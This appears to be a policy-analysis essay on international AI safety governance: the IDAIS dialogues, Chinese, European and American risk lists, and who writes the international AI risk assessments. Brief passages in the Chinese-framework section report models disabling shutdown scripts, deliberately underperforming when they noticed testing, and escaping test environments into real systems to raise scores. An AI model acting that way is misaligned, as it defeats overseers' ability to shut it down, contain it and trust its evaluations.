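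### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest tie between the Western and Chinese communities is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that have each ended with a joint statement. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang convened the first meeting, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

| Meeting | What the statement called for |
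|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Registration and audits of advanced systems, procedures to shut them down, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines for AI systems |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international body for emergency preparedness, proof of safety from developers, and global funds for safety research |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines, and research on systems that are safe by design |
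| London, April 2026 | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Beijing red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would forbid AI systems to:

1. copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help;
2. act to increase their own power unduly;
3. substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
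4. carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own;
5. consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines.

The Venice statement dealt with enforcement. Gardels printed its recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The statement proposed that scientists agree on early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model comes close to a red line. Developers whose models passed a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is very unlikely to cause harm. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued.

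By 2026 the emphasis had shifted from AI that escapes control to people who misuse it. The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in English and Chinese, predicted that groups with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. It called for tests before release, delays if the tests reveal danger, and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. It mentions loss of control only near the end, as a later risk. Washington and Beijing can probably discuss misuse by terrorists more easily, since neither government has to accept a theory about superintelligence to want to prevent such misuse.

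The organisers come mainly from the Western safety community. The first meeting was a project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, and two people who worked on it, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series (*Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*). Heide previously studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists two grants to the Safe AI Forum totalling $1,167,513. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $450,000. Chinese institutions have helped as hosts. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, were partners for the 2025 meeting.

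Other meetings have included a wider group. In May 2026 Singapore held its second scientific exchange on AI safety. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people from Fudan University, Huawei and the Japanese government's AI safety institute.

### Independent agreement or the spread of one group's ideas

Policy analysts have treated the dialogues as evidence that Chinese and Western experts see the same dangers. In October 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described a surprising convergence in how the two groups understood frontier risks, and noted that leading scientists on both sides had signed joint statements. The signatures are stronger evidence if the signatories reached their views independently.

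The document that CnAISDA presented at its 2025 launch very probably drew directly on the dialogue statements. The Beijing statement says governments should have the means "to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The document's Chinese version contains an almost literal translation of that phrase, although the English version changes "distribution" to "proliferation". The document also calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines", as the Venice statement does. Xue had signed two of the first three dialogue statements, and Xue's institute at Tsinghua co-hosted the launch.

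Chinese scientists had helped to write the statements, so CnAISDA's position is not a Western import. Its document also departs from them by putting the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, listing disinformation among the main misuses of AI, and asking leading countries to help developing ones build their capacity. Fu publicly contradicted Bengio over open models, which anyone can download, arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Chinese experts who disagree with their Western colleagues on these points presumably believe what they sign about loss of control.

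Their careers make complete independence unlikely. Yao spent decades in the United States and taught at Princeton before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. Zhang and Xue both have American doctorates, Xue's from Carnegie Mellon. Zeng, who took degrees in Beijing, is the best candidate for a separate line of thought, but also signed the 2023 extinction statement and advised on the Safety Report. Even the Chinese concern of the late 2010s came more than a decade after Bostrom's paperclip paper. Singer and colleagues regard CnAISDA as a case of international ideas about AI safety taking root in a different political system.

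The meetings also drew on a selective group, since organisers of a dialogue on extreme risks invite people who take such risks seriously. The same four conveners attended both the first meeting and the fifth. Five statements from overlapping groups are much weaker evidence than five independent findings would be. The AI Impacts survey is better evidence that concern extends beyond this group, because it included thousands of researchers who had no part in the dialogues, and those educated in Asia were no less worried about extinction than the rest.

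Laboratory work could provide a stricter test of this agreement. Shanghai AI Laboratory and other Chinese institutions already run their own evaluations, including tests of whether models can advise users on making dangerous chemicals. If they found the same dangerous abilities as British testers, using different models and methods, the agreement would no longer depend on which experts had met each other. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear.

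### Rivalry between states and competition between experts

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis at William & Mary in Virginia, Kalish (2025) asked why this transnational network had not gained lasting influence on policy. Drawing on case studies of the United States and China from 2015 to 2024, Kalish blamed competition between the great powers. In Washington, early interest in safety rules under President Biden gave way to deregulation and strategic aims. In Beijing, officials supported ethical principles but put ideological conformity and national security first.

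Events in early 2025 fit the argument. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office, and Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The US government also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on a list that restricts trade with it, which makes technical cooperation harder. Later events fit less well, since California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risk and Xi has spoken publicly about loss of control.

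Rivalry is also hard to separate from other causes. Singer and colleagues trace China's turn towards promoting AI partly to the need for economic growth after the Covid-19 lockdowns. India, which is not competing for first place in AI, and France both left out loss of control when they announced their safety institutes. Rivalry may sometimes even help the safety community. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, suggested that Chinese leaders pay more attention to safety now that their models are near the frontier, because they want to be credible as global leaders. Kalish's explanation is therefore more convincing for cooperation between the two governments than for what each does at home.

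Schopmans (2026) argues in *The global governance of … what exactly?* that communities from computer science to civil society competed to define what AI is, which problems it causes and how to govern it, and that the results shaped the institutions that followed. On this view, experts did more than advise on a problem that governments had already recognised. The European group of 2018 treated AI as a set of products that could violate people's rights. The American and British safety community treated it as a future agent that might escape control, and Chinese regulators first treated it as a source of dangerous content.

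Schopmans's account explains why expert groups within one country can disagree more than groups in different countries. Safety researchers in London and Beijing have written joint statements, while researchers on AI ethics and on AI safety in the United States mostly work separately. The account cannot show which definition is right, but it may well depend on which experts reached a ministry first whether the ministry checks if AI models can help make viruses before it checks hiring software for bias.

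## The AI risks named in Chinese, European and American official documents

Chinese, European and American official documents all list weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among the risks of AI. All three jurisdictions also list loss of control, although the clearest American statement is in Californian law. The lists differ on social order, fundamental rights and strategic competition. Governments advised by experts who saw different dangers ought to produce different lists, so the overlap is some evidence of worldwide agreement. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the lists draw on the same experts, and governments can use the same phrase to mean different things.

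### The main documents

China's fullest list of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has revised every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The current edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), sorts risks into flaws inherent in the technology, such as invented answers; risks from using it, such as cyberattacks; and wider effects on society. Research institutes and companies helped to draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The law scholar Wen Yuheng said in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may follow it.

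Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese institute, and Concordia AI published their own risk management framework for frontier AI in 2025. The laboratory then tested models in seven areas for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025): cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. For each risk, the testers considered where a model would operate, who or what would cause the harm, and which ability would make it possible. An updated report under the same title by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) covers five areas and leaves out biological and chemical risks, though the framework still includes them.

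The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The definition is broad, so the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) specifies four risks that developers must always assess:

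- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyber offence;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, which can harm people without being especially capable. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 the EU postponed the obligations on those systems by 16 months.

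Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a mass-casualty or billion-dollar incident counts as a catastrophe only if a frontier model contributed to it in one of three ways. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

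The federal government has no comparable law, so its view of AI risk must be inferred from plans and orders. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models". According to Tanner and colleagues, the order asks developers to give the government access to these models up to 30 days before release, but it makes participation voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing.

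| Risk | China | European Union | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (2025 edition) | Specified systemic risk | Expert-level help with such weapons | Subject of model tests (2025 plan) |
| Cyberattacks | Easier attacks, and agents that attack unprompted | Specified systemic risk | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | Clearinghouse for software flaws (2026 order) |
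| Loss of control | Principle of "preventing loss of control" | Specified systemic risk | Model that evades its developer or user | In President Biden's 2023 order, now rescinded |
| Mass manipulation | Emotional dependence and manipulation | Specified systemic risk | Not listed | Not listed |
| Content and social order | Illegal output, effects on social order | Rules on labelling deepfakes | Not listed | "Ideological bias" in models (2025 plan) |
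| Fundamental rights | Bias, misuse of personal data | Part of the definition of systemic risk | Not listed | Free speech (2025 plan) |
| Strategic competition | Foreign export controls | Not listed | Not listed | Losing the lead in the "AI race" |

### Dangers on every list

China's warnings about weapons have become more specific. In the 2025 edition of its framework, TC260 wrote that extremists and terrorists might use AI to gain knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and advised developers to keep sensitive material about such weapons out of training data. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call this passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern AI training inevitably takes in such knowledge.

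The 2026 edition goes further on cyberattacks than the European or Californian lists. TC260 warns that attackers can now mount complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail. It also warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may decide on its own to attack another system. California's law covers a similar case, a cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

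The Chinese treatment of loss of control has changed most. The 2024 edition mentioned the extreme possibility that AI might develop self-awareness beyond human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In 2025 TC260 proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for emergencies. In 2026 it reported that some models had already altered or disabled a script meant to shut them down, and that others had noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. It also described models that had broken out of a test environment and into real outside systems while trying to raise their test scores.

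TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports without naming the companies, but the cases closely resemble incidents at American developers. Researchers in Berkeley reported in 2025 that OpenAI models had sabotaged a shutdown script, and Tanner and colleagues mention a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's internal data during OpenAI's tests of unreleased models. Officials in Beijing are therefore probably relying in part on evidence from the same few laboratories as officials in London and Sacramento. If those laboratories neglect some dangers in their tests, the gap will affect Chinese assessments too.

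Loss of control has become less prominent in federal policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, named three dangers of powerful models, including that they might evade human control through deception. The 2025 plan called for research on AI control, but its passage on the national security risks of frontier models focused on weapons, cyberattacks and security flaws. SB 53 and a similar law in New York now contain the main American rules on loss of control.

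### Why the short lists match

The seven areas that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested fit almost perfectly into the four risks in the European code. Cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and manipulation each have a direct counterpart. The other four areas, from strategic deception to collusion, are ways in which people could lose control of AI, which is the code's fourth risk. The laboratory and the group of experts working for the European Commission arrived at their lists in the same summer.

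The Chinese, European and American lists of AI risks share some of their origins. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report and helped to convene the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, also chaired one of the four expert groups that drafted the European code. A Concordia AI staff member helped to write the report. According to Tanner and colleagues, the incident-reporting provisions of California's SB 53 also draw on the report. They also summarise a July 2026 policy dialogue in which participants noted that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law as well.

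Some Chinese experts describe the convergence as deliberate. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told China Daily that the 2025 framework aligned China further with international norms and responded to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI". Governments may have good reasons to adopt such concepts, but like the scientists who signed joint statements, they did not reach agreement independently.

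The 2025 Chinese framework covers nearly 30 risks, so it would overlap with almost any list of four. TC260 included weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it considers them worth mentioning, but it may not rank them as high as the European code does.

The rules each government enforces are a better guide to its priorities than the risks its documents name. Sheehan and Singer conclude that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and that privacy, discrimination and jobs have been secondary. China legally requires companies to control political content but only recommends that they address loss of control. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk but does not regulate what chatbots say about politics.

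Chinese standards bodies can turn guidance into rules quickly. TC260 published a plan for technical standards four months after its first AI Safety Governance Framework, and standards for labelling AI-generated content took effect within the following year. Ten days after the 2025 edition of the framework, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. The 2025 edition has five grades, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A regulator could use these grades to give catastrophic risks more legal weight than their place on a long list of risks suggests.

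### Dangers that only some governments name

The Chinese documents emphasise social order. In 2024 TC260 warned that AI was transforming attitudes to employment, fertility and education, and challenging the "traditional social order". In 2025 it added that demand for traditional labour would fall significantly. The 2026 edition refers several times to models that produce illegal information, which in China includes political content that many other countries allow.

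American official documents also show concern about political content. In its 2025 plan, the White House told federal agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems were "free from top-down ideological bias". It also told the US standards agency to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. The evidence on misinformation had not changed in a way that justified the deletion. American risk lists from before and after the plan would differ greatly, but the difference would reflect an election more than any change in expert opinion.

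The European Union gives fundamental rights the most weight. The AI Act counts a serious threat to them as a systemic risk, and it regulates software for hiring, policing and credit decisions mainly because of its effects on individuals. SB 53 leaves out such harms unless they kill or injure enough people or cause enough financial damage. Chinese documents mention discrimination and personal data protection, but they place individuals' rights alongside the public interest and national security. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) listed all three among the things the 2025 framework should protect.

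China and the United States both treat their rivalry as a risk, and each sees the danger in the other's conduct or success. TC260's list of AI security risks includes the use of export controls by "individual countries" to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. It does not name the United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China. In Washington, officials use the rivalry to argue against regulation. David Sacks, who was leading the administration's AI policy, presented the White House's March 2026 national policy framework for AI as a response to state laws that could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to *The White House Releases A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Yao and Lin, 2026).

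National interest may also influence how officials describe technical risks. TC260 points out that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot audit their safeguards and users cannot adjust them. Both criticisms are reasonable, but the leading closed models are mostly American, and Chinese developers promote their open models partly by arguing that security teams can inspect them, as The Straits Times noted in September 2026.

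### Catalogues that combine the lists

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (2024), by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, breaks down eight government policies from China, the European Union and the United States, along with 16 company policies, into 314 specific risks. It groups these under four headings: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. This common vocabulary makes it possible to see when two policies forbid the same thing in different words. (The lead author, Yi Zeng of Virginia Tech, is not the Yi Zeng who led two of the Chinese surveys.)

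The study is now mainly of historical value. Its American government source was the Biden order, which no longer applies, and its Chinese sources were mostly rules on content and algorithms. The study also came out before TC260's framework, the European code and SB 53. A reader who relied on it today would underestimate how much Chinese and European documents cover loss of control.

The best-known catalogue of AI risks is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues introduced in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). They searched academic databases, followed up references and consulted experts to find existing frameworks, then extracted the risks and sorted them into a common scheme. The first version combined 43 frameworks, and the current one combines 74 and has 24 categories.

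The catalogue's sources are international, but its search favours work in English. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote some of the frameworks, including one on the safety of Chinese language models, but they published them in English. TC260 issues an official English translation of its framework, which makes it easier to find than one that exists only in Chinese, Arabic or Portuguese. Counting the authors' countries would therefore overstate how many different debates the catalogue covers. People who write risk frameworks also read one another's work, so the 74 frameworks contain far fewer than 74 independent opinions about which risks to include.

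The choice of categories affects every study that uses them. The 2026 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate the repository's 24 categories. One of these is AI welfare and rights, the possibility that people mistreat AI systems capable of suffering. Neither SB 53 nor the European code's list of four specified risks includes it. No category corresponds to a country losing its supply of chips, or to threats to social order in the Chinese sense. The nearest are broad headings such as competitive dynamics and pollution of the information ecosystem. Cyberattacks and weapons share a category, although all the governments compared here treat them separately. A health ministry therefore cannot tell from the Delphi panel's 21.0% for that category how much of the danger comes from engineered viruses.

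Adding Chinese or African experts to a panel that rates a fixed list of risks would change the ratings but not the list. To find out whether these experts see different dangers, organisers would have to let them propose categories before the rating begins.

### One word for different things

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese text on "AI safety" may also be about national security. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested how far such differences go. They collected policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025 and measured which words tend to appear within 15 words of "safety" or *anquan*. Their measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, is

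NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −ln p(x,y),

where p(x) is the share of 15-word stretches that contain one word, p(y) is the share that contain the other, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means that the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they always appear together.

| Texts | Closest word to "safety" | Score | Next closest |
|---|---|---|---|
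| European Union | Health | 0.517 | Security |
| United States | Robustness | 0.383 | Reliability |
| China | Stability | 0.242 | Evaluation or testing |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three jurisdictions govern different things under the same name. In their account, the EU certifies AI as a product that must not injure people, the United States tries to make AI systems work reliably, and China protects social order. They argue that better coordination cannot remove these differences, because officials who agree on the word "safety" would still start different administrative procedures.

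The European result is the most solid. About 73% of the European 15-word windows that contain "health" also contain "safety", compared with roughly 22% of European windows in general. The American result is very weak because the link between safety and robustness seems to rest on one sentence. "Robustness" appears in just 15 windows, the number a single mention produces as the window slides past it. The Chinese link between *anquan* and stability rests on about nine mentions. Judging by the scores, the American collection is also only about a third the size of the Chinese one.

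The broader conclusion also goes too far. Guo and Zhang's collection ends in 2025 and gives much weight to Chinese rules on generated content, but TC260 has recently described models that deceive their testers, a risk that safety researchers in London would recognise. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe an ideal that officials may not follow in practice. Their study supports the claim that governments attach different purposes to general words such as "safety" better than it supports the claim that they mean different things by "cyberattack".

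### What governments choose to say

The risks a government lists also reflect what it finds useful to say, which may differ from what its experts believe. In the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, both American-educated and Chinese-educated respondents rated managing US–China competition as less important than preventing critical AI failures. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

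Diplomacy can affect which risks a document names. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, examined a Chinese government white paper on arms control that linked AI to dangerous chemicals but not to nuclear or biological weapons. The newsletter suggested that the authors may simply have wanted to draw attention to China's leading role in a workshop on AI and chemical safety. Other Chinese bodies had already mentioned the biological and nuclear risks. AI Safety in China (2026) reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and AI-related biological risks shortly before talks with the United States.

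Observers disagree about the intended audience of the Chinese framework. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) lists promoting consensus among governments and international organisations as one of its purposes, and each edition comes with an English translation. But Sheehan and Singer think the 2025 edition was mainly addressed to Chinese regulators and companies. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly, and the first edition had already led to domestic standards. If they are right, the 2025 edition reflects fairly accurately what the government's technical advisers worry about. Geopolitechs is more sceptical about those advisers' influence, observing that many academic debates on AI in China seem to have little effect on policy.

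After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US and Chinese officials described the leaders' agreement on AI differently. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that neither government had included the commitment Bessent described in a written statement.

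Bessent's version concerns commanders and weapons. The Chinese wording could cover that too, but it also closely matches the principle in TC260's framework on preventing loss of control, published two months earlier, where it refers mainly to misbehaving agents and criminal misuse of AI. Sheehan and Singer add another possible meaning, since in China human control over AI also implies the party's control. A safety researcher, a general and a party official could all endorse the phrase but expect different rules from it.

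## Who writes the international assessments of AI risk

National lists of AI risks draw partly on the same experts and laboratory reports. Governments have also set up two standing assessments to give themselves a firmer common basis. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 Bletchley summit. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), whose 40 members published their first report in July 2026.

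Nearly all the writers of the Safety Report work in North America or Europe, and experts from other regions mostly comment on drafts. The UN Panel's members come from 37 countries and write their own text, but several have made their careers far from the country they nominally represent. Some people work on both, including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

### Writers and advisers of the Safety Report

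The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) credits over 100 experts. Only about a third of them, a writing team led by Bengio, had "full discretion" over the content, and the rest commented on it.

The text names 33 writers besides Bengio. Thirty work at institutions in North America or Europe, including about a dozen in Britain and eleven in the United States. Two, Stephen Clare and Girish Sastry, are independent, and Kwan Yee Ng works at Concordia AI in Beijing. None of the 33 works at an institution in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. The American share is smaller among the five people who led the whole text or a chapter. Four of them work in France, Germany or Britain, and the fifth is Clare.

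A writer's institution is only a rough guide to their expertise. Scott Singer, a writer, and Jane Munga, a senior adviser, are both at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank based in Washington, but Singer specialises in China and Munga in African technology policy. The writers also do not all share the outlook of the AI safety community. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, for instance, is a prominent critic of predictions that superintelligence will soon transform the world.

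The writers first send early drafts to outside specialists. They then circulate a full draft to three groups:

- The Expert Advisory Panel, which has one nominee each from 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The countries include China, India, Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.
- Twenty-four senior advisers, who are well-known researchers. Four work at institutions outside North America and Europe: Teresa Ludermir in Brazil, Alvaro Soto in Chile, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua University. Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because of its questions, is also in this group.
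- Companies and civil society groups. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reviewed the 2026 edition, as did the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda.

The writers adopt the comments they find appropriate. The country nominees gave "technical feedback only" and do not endorse any policy. According to a July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, they are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries. Some nominees, such as those from China and India, are researchers, while those from Kenya and Nigeria work for their countries' technology ministries.

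This arrangement stops governments from deleting findings that embarrass them. But advisers who comment on a finished draft can correct a claim more easily than they can add a subject. A Nigerian adviser who thinks the report neglects a danger can say so, but 33 people who work elsewhere decide whether to write about it. The ground rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) allow the writers to record dissenting views, which helps an adviser who disputes a finding more than one who thinks a topic is missing.

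Britain also supplies much of the administration. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work at the British government's AI Security Institute, and the other five work at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

### What the 2026 edition left out

Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote explains that the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Eight risks remain:

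- malicious use, through scams and other AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons;
- malfunctions, which means unreliable systems and loss of control;
- systemic effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

The report gives two reasons for its narrower scope. The evidence on frontier risks is very uncertain, so careful analysis is especially useful there. A narrower report would also complement other assessments, such as the UN Panel's, which could cover human rights, fairness and privacy.

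The argument from uncertainty is reasonable. A regulator who wants to know how AI threatens privacy can study hundreds of decisions by European data protection authorities, but has no comparable record on loss of control. The division of labour was less well timed. When the Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, the UN Panel had no members. The General Assembly appointed them nine days later, and they had about three months to cover the whole field. The 2025 Safety Report had covered the four subjects more fully than the Panel could in that time.

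The concentration of writers in North America and Europe does little to explain the decision to drop bias. American researchers dominate published work on bias even more than published work on safety, so a team that followed the literature at home would have kept the subject. Governments issued the Bletchley Declaration at the summit that gave the series its mandate. It emphasised risks from frontier AI, and Bengio and colleagues cite it in support of their focus.

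The 2026 edition's restriction to emerging risks matters more for some countries than for others. The edition defines an emerging risk by how advanced the model is, not by how many people an older model harms. It therefore excludes a hiring tool that runs on an outdated model and rejects qualified applicants in Nairobi. It would exclude the same tool in Boston, but people there have other institutions that study the problem.

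### Why American support ended

In July 2025 the UK government's list of advisers still included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, but by February 2026 the United States was no longer on the list. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, and it is unclear whether officials objected to the content or wanted to avoid international commitments in general.

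The timing favours the broader explanation, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The officials had read the drafts, so they may still have objected to the content. Either way, the decision did not come from a lack of American influence over the text, since eleven writers and about nine senior advisers had posts at American institutions, and the largest American AI companies reviewed the draft.

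The withdrawal therefore had little effect on whose expertise went into the report. The United States lost an official adviser who could comment on drafts and promote the findings in Washington, but American researchers still helped write the report. Their judgments can still reach American lawmakers in other ways, as when California drew on the Safety Report for the incident-reporting rules in SB 53.

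### How the UN chose its panel

The UN Panel's members write the report themselves, without a separate layer of country advisers. The General Assembly set up the panel by consensus in August 2025, and an open call that autumn drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations. About one applicant in 65 was selected. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* names the UN's digital technology office, its telecommunications agency (ITU) and UNESCO as reviewers of the applications.

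The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then proposed 40 members, 21 men and 19 women. Expertise was the main criterion, but he also had to balance disciplines, regions and gender, include developing countries, and consider nominations from governments. No more than two members could share a nationality. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The UN cannot review or veto their findings.

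The Assembly voted on the whole list on 12 February 2026. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote.

The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate argued that the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. But the panel has no regulatory power, and the Assembly had created it without a vote six months earlier. The argument about the UN's mandate could not apply to the Safety Report, which Britain runs. Together, the two refusals suggest that Washington objects to international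 assessments of AI more generally.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, citing the member's links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The members' first report describes its text as a broad consensus that does not commit any member to every point, and it does not show who disagreed with what.

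### Where the members come from and where they work

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives a country and a short profile for each of the 40 members. The table counts them first by that country and then by the location of the main post in their profile.

| Region | By country listed | By workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 12 | 10 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 2 |
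| Europe, including Russia | 12 | 11 |
| United States and Canada | 3 | 9 |
| Oceania | 1 | 1 |
| Workplace unclear | – | 4 |

Only two of the panel's members are listed under the United States, but at least seven have their main post there. The other five are listed under Senegal, Iran, Latvia, Italy, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the panel and runs the news site Rappler, is also a professor at Columbia University in New York.

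The African total changes most. Four of the eight members from African countries work outside Africa: Adji Bousso Dieng at Princeton, Rita Orji at Dalhousie University in Canada, Mennatallah El-Assady at ETH Zürich and Tegawendé Bissyandé at the University of Luxembourg. Vukosi Marivate works in South Africa, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Uganda and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse in Kenya. The eighth, Awa Bousso Dramé, heads a company, but the profile does not give its location.

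Even when members are counted by where they work, the UN Panel is much more geographically diverse than the Safety Report's writing team. Between 50% and 60% of its members work in Europe, the United States or Canada, depending on how the four unclear cases are counted, compared with 91% of the Safety Report's writers. But some members from different countries work at the same university. Dieng and Aleksandra Korolova, who represent Senegal and Latvia, both teach at Princeton, and El-Assady and the German member Bernhard Schölkopf both have posts at ETH Zürich.

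### Is origin or workplace the better measure?

Counting by origin assumes that people keep their knowledge of a country when they emigrate. Someone who grew up in Burkina Faso will probably know more about its languages, schools and clinics than a colleague who has only read about them. Bissyandé has also kept working ties there and co-founded an AI centre at a university in Ouagadougou. A count by workplace would list Bissyandé only under Luxembourg.

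Counting experts by workplace assumes that colleagues, employers and funders shape their judgment more than where they grew up does. A professor at Princeton, whatever their nationality, applies for American grants, teaches American students and hears about the incidents that worry American officials. A selection committee that checked only nationality could fill every regional quota with people from a few rich universities.

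In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, Chinese-educated researchers, most of whom had left China, differed from American-educated ones far more in their trust in the Chinese government than in their ratings of particular risks. Researchers' origins therefore seem to influence their views of governments even after they emigrate, and to have less influence on their views of how dangerous a model is. Views of governments matter for questions such as who should control a powerful model.

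Neither measure shows who employs each member. Tadesse works in Kenya for Microsoft, and the French member, Joëlle Barral, works in Paris for Google DeepMind. With these two, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, and the seven members whose main post is in the United States, ten members, a quarter of the panel, work mainly for an American university or American-owned company. The total would be twelve if it included Ressa, who is a professor at Columbia, and Tuka Alhanai, who leads research at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus.

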